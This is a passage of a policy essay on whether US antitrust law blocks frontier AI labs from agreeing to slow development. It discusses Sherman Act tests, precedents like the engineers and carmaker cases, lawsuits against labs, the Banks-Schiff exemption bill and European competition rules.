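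Some critics doubt that evaluators can do this job without government backing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. Karpf expects that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff will eventually apply for jobs there. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic suggest that the prospect of such jobs hasn't yet silenced it. But METR can't punish a lab for breaking a promise, so any penalty has to come from customers, rivals or the state.

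Better information can also make a race worse near the end. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows firms during development but makes the last stage, when one of them might break away, less stable. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that teams often take more risks when they know how strong their rivals are. Checking whether each lab keeps to a speed limit seems safer in this respect than giving a full account of who is ahead.

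### Rivals abroad

All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American. If they all slowed to half speed and Chinese labs didn't slow down, a Chinese lab six months behind would catch up in 12 months. A promise that requires every lab in the world to slow down may never take effect, because one refusal can block it. The leading labs could start at once with a promise that covers only them, but it would get harder to keep as other labs caught up.

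Fudenberg and Koh's model offers a partial solution. In their cooperative equilibrium, only the leader holds back, while the firm behind develops at full speed until it catches up, after which both keep to the safe pace. The leading labs therefore wouldn't need the others to slow down until they caught up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But this arrangement requires the leader to give up its lead, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

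Amodei proposes restricting China's progress while seeking an agreement with it. He supports export controls on AI technology and welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also argues that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may be true now, but the size of the advantage limits how long the precautions can last.

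*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner gains. These supporters usually picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, visible restraint by American labs could make Chinese restraint somewhat more likely. None of this evidence shows how the Chinese government would respond.

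The vaccine makers also had a foreign competitor that ignored their standard. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before any large trial had finished. The nine companies could still keep their pledge, because Sputnik couldn't enter the American market without the FDA's approval. In AI, by contrast, a Chinese lab can put a model's weights online, and American companies can download them the same day.

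## Does antitrust law block safety agreements, and would an exemption help?

Even if the leading American labs all wanted to slow down together, their lawyers might advise against signing an agreement because of antitrust law. Agreements between competitors are suspect under that law because companies have often used them to raise prices or avoid improving their products. US law probably lets labs warn each other about dangers and agree on how to test their models. A joint limit on the speed of development would do more to slow a race, but it is legally much riskier.

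### The Sherman Act's two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. They use two tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements, such as those that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, without considering whether they did any good. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh their effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising a product's price or lowering its quality. The companies can reply that it also helped competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. They still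 lose if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Both tests require an agreement, so Anthropic ran little risk under section 1 when it decided by itself to postpone training its next model. A conditional commitment is harder to classify. If one lab says publicly that it will slow down if its rivals do, and the rivals reply that they will, a court might find an agreement even though nobody signed anything.

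Customers who win such a case can recover three times what they lost, and any one company in the agreement may have to pay the whole amount. State attorneys general can sue too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a lab's chief lawyer has to ask whether the company wants to spend years in court, even if it might win. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, favours clearer protection for safety cooperation but opposes a general exemption for AI labs.

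### Where three agreements fall

| Agreement | Likely test | Legal risk | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Rule of reason | Low | Adding prices or launch plans, or shutting out rivals |
| A common testing standard | Rule of reason | Low to moderate | Stopping firms from doing more, or shutting out rivals |
| A joint limit on the speed of development | Possibly the per se rule | High | Binding terms and penalties |

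Labs might want to discuss threats such as distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page bill summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. If Anthropic shared the details of those accounts, OpenAI could block the same people, and neither company would raise its prices or release less.

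But a group that shares security information can also exclude competitors. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it gave early access to Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 companies, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, warned that this could break section 1, because Google could repair its browser before smaller rivals could repair theirs, and the members might exchange more than security information. Singh didn't claim the members had done anything illegal, but wanted regulators to supervise the group.

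A common testing standard might require every lab to check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Each lab would decide when to release its models, and customers could compare the results. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to such standards, but they also know that companies can misuse them. In 1980, manufacturers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of the National Electrical Code, the leading US code for wiring in buildings. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury held the largest of these manufacturers liable, even though it found that the company had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988.

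A joint limit on speed is much closer to a classic cartel, because competitors would be agreeing to supply less or to supply later. Felstead examines a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer and every lab with a similar model pause until they have dealt with the danger.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each decides separately whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a contract with each other, a court might apply the per se rule. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend a scheme in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but one lab's failed test would still restrict what another could sell.

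A joint promise needs a clear trigger, checks and penalties to work, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made an agreement. US courts also generally won't enforce a contract that breaks the Sherman Act, so the labs couldn't rely on a judge to punish a lab that broke the agreement.

Even OpenAI's old promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI could raise antitrust problems. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that OpenAI could legally decide on its own to stop competing. But OpenAI also promised to help the rival and to settle the details case by case, which would presumably require the rival's consent. A court might see the result as an agreement between competitors to take a product off the market.

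### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

The labs might answer that slowing down protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would push engineers to bid low and then save money through careless work, making buildings and bridges less safe.

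The society's argument is essentially the theory that a commercial safety race leads to corner-cutting. The Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", but didn't find it false. It held that courts applying the rule of reason decide whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and can't consider the argument that competition itself is bad. Congress had already chosen competition as the general policy, and only Congress could make an exception for a dangerous industry.

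Safety can still matter under the ruling. A common test can help customers see which model is safer, and so encourage labs to compete on safety. A court can accept that argument because it favours competition. A speed limit on development is much harder to defend this way, since its purpose is to stop labs from competing as hard as they otherwise would.

Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because its dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. However, the engineers' case also involved danger to outsiders, since a badly designed bridge can kill people who didn't hire the engineer. The main difference is the scale of the possible harm. That might persuade a judge, but a lab that relied on it would be taking a large risk.

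### Clearance without an exemption

Companies have several ways to reduce the legal risk without a new law, but none of them clearly protects a private agreement on speed.

| Route | What it offers | Could it cover a joint speed limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | An explanation of how the agencies interpret the law | Only in part, because private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intention about one proposal | Only in part, for the same reason |
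| Law on joint research and standards | The rule of reason, and lower damages after notice | No, because it excludes limits on output |
| Defense Production Act | A defence in court for an agreement that the government sponsors | Possibly, if officials find it necessary for national defence |

The simplest of these is guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public for ideas for a replacement, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group. Meanwhile, they told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions. CEI, a free-market research group, asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security in particular. By August they had issued nothing on the subject.

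A company with a specific plan can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In July 2020 the department sent such a letter to six drug makers, including Eli Lilly, Amgen and AstraZeneca. The companies wanted to share information about factories, raw materials and spare capacity so they could quickly produce any COVID-19 antibody treatments that worked. They promised not to exchange prices, and the department said it didn't intend to challenge the plan.

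The letter shows that competitors can get clearance for urgent work on public health. During the pandemic, the agencies promised to answer such requests within seven days of getting the information they needed, a process that often takes months. But the drug makers wanted to increase production, which antitrust law is meant to encourage, while labs that want to delay their products would be asking to do the opposite. A letter also doesn't bind a court or stop customers from suing, and the department can later change its position.

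A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount. Congress extended the law in 2004 to organisations that write standards, but the extension protects only the organisations, not the companies that take part. Labs could use the act to develop safety tests together. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary limits on output when labs discover a specific danger.

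The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president's officials organise voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and it gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Government officials supervise the companies' meetings. In August 2020 the emergency agency FEMA used the act to coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies.

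In principle, the government could sponsor a similar agreement on dangerous AI. But officials would have to want one and explain why slower development at home helps national defence, when many of them believe the country has to stay ahead of China.

### A different balance in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include those that limit "technical development". A joint limit on the pace of development would fit that description. But the article permits an agreement if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in the market.

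These conditions give companies more room to defend a limit on output than American law does. In 1999 the European Commission, which enforces the rules, let the makers of more than 90% of Europe's washing machines agree to stop producing the least efficient models. Buyers would pay more for a machine but save on electricity. The Commission also counted the benefit of cleaner air and estimated that society would gain more than seven times the machines' extra cost.

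Labs might similarly argue that a lower risk of catastrophe benefits their users along with everyone else, but this would be harder to prove than a saving on electricity bills. The Commission is more comfortable with joint research, particularly when the partners bring different skills, and its guidelines set out conditions for sharing information and writing standards. However, companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they get it wrong. American labs sell in Europe, so a US exemption alone wouldn't remove this risk.

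### When carmakers worked together on pollution

Regulators have reason to distrust companies that say they are cooperating for the public good. In the 1950s American carmakers began a joint programme on smog and agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that since 1953 they had used the programme to avoid competing to make cleaner cars.

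According to the complaint, the companies agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models before fitting cars sold outside California with a device that recycled engine fumes. They could have fitted it a year earlier, and at least some had been willing to do so if there was no industry-wide agreement. The department also accused them of trying to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models, before state pressure made them move a year sooner. The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court tested the evidence. The settlement barred them from restraining competition over pollution controls and made them license existing patents free of charge.

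The second case, which ended with an admission, involved Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. They held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. A larger tank would have let a car use more fluid and clean its exhaust better than the law required. Because of the agreement, each company could be confident that the others wouldn't compete in this way.

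In July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. The Commission still accepted the companies' work on a standard opening for the AdBlue tank, on the quality of the fluid and on shared software for dosing it.

A safety standard is much less risky as a minimum than as a maximum. If labs agree to run at least 20 tests each, one lab can still attract customers by running 30. Agreeing that 20 is enough removes a reason to do better. In Tsoy's model, competing businesses choose more safety than would maximise their joint profit, so they would have a motive to lower it if they could agree on safety privately.

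The 1961 agreement is also uncomfortably similar in form to a joint pause by AI labs, since in both cases rivals agree not to introduce a technology before a certain date. The carmakers delayed a device that made their products safer, whereas labs would say they were delaying a dangerous technology. But a new AI model may be both more dangerous and better at finding security flaws, so a regulator could find it hard to tell whether a pause would mainly delay a danger or a safety improvement.

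### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

These old problems became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He accepted that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote that the government didn't need to take part in the labs' discussions, but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (reported in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to start its part of the work.

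Within a week, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and ask for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

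*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

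The plaintiffs face two difficulties. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, they need facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Altman's clearest promise was to let in outside evaluators, which doesn't limit how fast OpenAI works. They would also have to show that slower progress harmed subscribers. But even small losses per subscriber could lead to large damages. If a slowdown reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 5%, each subscriber would lose $12 a year. For 10 million subscribers, triple damages would be $360 million.

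The case was less than three months old in early December, so it is still weak evidence of what the law allows. But it shows that a lab can be sued after only discussing a slowdown in public, which supports Amodei's concern about legal risk.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

Congress was already considering an exemption. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation, but it would also apply to AI that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, disrupt critical infrastructure, escape human control or dangerously improve itself.

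The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, as long as they first notified the Justice Department in writing. They wouldn't need the department's approval. The bill would exempt the notice from freedom-of-information requests, so the public couldn't see it.

A company could use the exemption only as a defence after someone sued. It would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. Even then, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the agreement by showing that it would probably increase the risks overall.

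These conditions would deter some abuse, but they also limit the protection. A joint delay would almost always save the labs money or help them compete in some way, so a plaintiff could dispute its purpose for years. The bill states that its information-sharing clause doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but it doesn't repeat this for joint delays, so the public would depend on the purpose test and the Justice Department in those cases.

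Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) lists Google, several trade groups and AI safety organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, as endorsers of the bill in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. Google, the only frontier lab on the list, would gain legal protection from the bill. The safety groups mainly want lower risks, while the sponsors also stress keeping America's lead over China. Sharing information about distillation serves all these aims, but they may conflict when labs propose to slow down.

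The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us's *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk listed no recorded votes on it as of late August. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Its supporters also tried to use the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, though it apparently didn't survive later negotiations. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another.

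The 2015 cybersecurity law that served as the model for the Banks and Schiff bill protects companies that share information about hacking. It is on a temporary extension and will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to use the defence bill to extend the law to 2035.

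According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This is broader than the "narrow waiver" for conversations in Amodei's essay. The Trump administration objected, calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

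The voluntary White House Accord of September 29 doesn't solve the antitrust problem, because a president can't waive the Sherman Act by approving of the companies' meetings. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for fixing prices, even if federal officials had known about the scheme and quietly approved it.

### Sued for slowing down and for carrying on

On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

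In *Buist*, public concern about safety from Musk and three of the companies' leaders is cited as evidence that they agreed to slow down, while in the Public Citizen case similar statements are cited as evidence that they are knowingly selling something dangerous. The cases are legally compatible because *Buist* challenges a private agreement and Public Citizen wants a court order. A lab that slowed down entirely independently would not break section 1 and would partly meet Public Citizen's demands, but it would risk losing its lead.

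If a court ordered all five companies to stop, each could obey without fear of an antitrust suit, since obeying a judge isn't a conspiracy. The order would also bind them all at once, which labs say they need before they can slow down. But it wouldn't cover foreign labs or any American company that the non-profits hadn't sued. Issuing it would also require one state's courts to decide how fast a major technology should develop, and a judge may well be reluctant to do that.

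### Does legal fear stop useful talks?

The best evidence that antitrust law blocks safety agreements comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation. They had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, and the two lawyers who wrote the article had worked on an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

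Fear of a lawsuit can stop labs from sharing safety warnings even if doing so is probably legal. Suppose a lab would gain $1 million a year from swapping warnings with a rival, and the public would gain far more. If the lab's lawyers see a 1% chance of losing a $360 million lawsuit, the expected cost is $3.6 million, so the lab stays silent. An exemption that cut the chance to 0.1% would lower the expected cost to $360,000, and the lab would share its warnings. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours restraint in antitrust enforcement, argues that most of the harm comes from projects like this that never begin.

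It is hard, though, to know how many conversations between labs antitrust law has discouraged. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released. Felstead thinks they may have feared closer scrutiny, but they also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models secret. Labs do cooperate in some ways, such as the joint assessment with METR. A company that doesn't want to help a rival can also use antitrust law as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that with legal protection companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

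Supporters of an exemption have a reasonable precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about hacking. Companies remained uncertain, so Congress passed a law in 2015 to protect this sharing. Just Security argues that the law made the legal position far clearer, even if it may not have changed much about what was legal. Legal protection doesn't guarantee that companies will share, however. A government inspector found that the number of warnings passing through the main federal sharing system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the protection was still in place.

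### Unnecessary, or a gift to the largest labs?

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. Several thought the rule of reason could handle genuine cooperation. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

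The Chamber lobbies for business in general, including companies that buy AI and companies that sell it. It quoted only a handful of its experts and didn't name them beside their answers, so this isn't a representative survey. But their answers don't simply follow the Chamber's interests. One expert even called for regulating AI in advance, arguing that the major developers don't have the right incentives to prevent harm.

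Guidance, the experts' preferred solution, works better for sharing information than for slowing down. It can reassure a lab that the government won't object to a warning about a dangerous flaw, but it can't stop subscribers from suing over a joint delay or change the ruling in the engineers' case. One of the experts argued that the ruling may prevent agencies from trading off competition against other benefits at all.

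In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. Their article appeared in the Washington Monthly, which has long criticised corporate monopolies, and Hanley has worked for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against them. The administration's complaint about moats is similar, but the administration's interest is in making American AI advance quickly.

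How much an exemption would protect the largest labs from competition depends on how they used it. An agreement that slowed only the leaders would protect them little, because smaller labs could use the time to catch up. Expensive common tests would protect the leaders more, since a start-up might not be able to afford them. So would a security partnership like Project Glasswing, if its members kept the benefits to themselves. Critics who worry about incumbents should therefore examine standards and membership rules as well as the request to slow down.

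An outsider can't tell from profits whether a safety agreement is honest. In the two-firm game, a genuine agreement makes both firms richer, as a cartel would. The extra profit comes from avoiding a disaster, not from overcharging customers, but the outsider may see only that competitors have stopped competing and are doing well.

Legal risk can still outweigh the benefit of such an agreement. In the game, the agreement raises each firm's expected payoff from 40 to 50. If losing an antitrust case would reduce each firm's payoff by 40, a more than one-in-four chance of losing would make them race. An exemption would remove that risk, but the firms would still have to trust each other, detect cheating and deal with rivals who refused to join.

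An exemption for sharing information about specific threats therefore seems worthwhile. It would probably do only modest good, but it has a close precedent and is fairly easy to police. The case for letting labs decide privately how much to delay is weaker, especially if they notify the government in secret and don't need its approval. Requiring labs to publish the terms of any agreement, set an end date and let each lab do more than the minimum would guard against a repeat of the carmakers' agreements.

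Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring labs to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Companies that obeyed it wouldn't be conspiring, so they wouldn't need an exemption. Unlike an exemption, the law would also bind a lab that refused to join its rivals' agreement. But Congress would have to decide where the threshold lies, and Felstead thinks this proposal is the least likely to happen soon.
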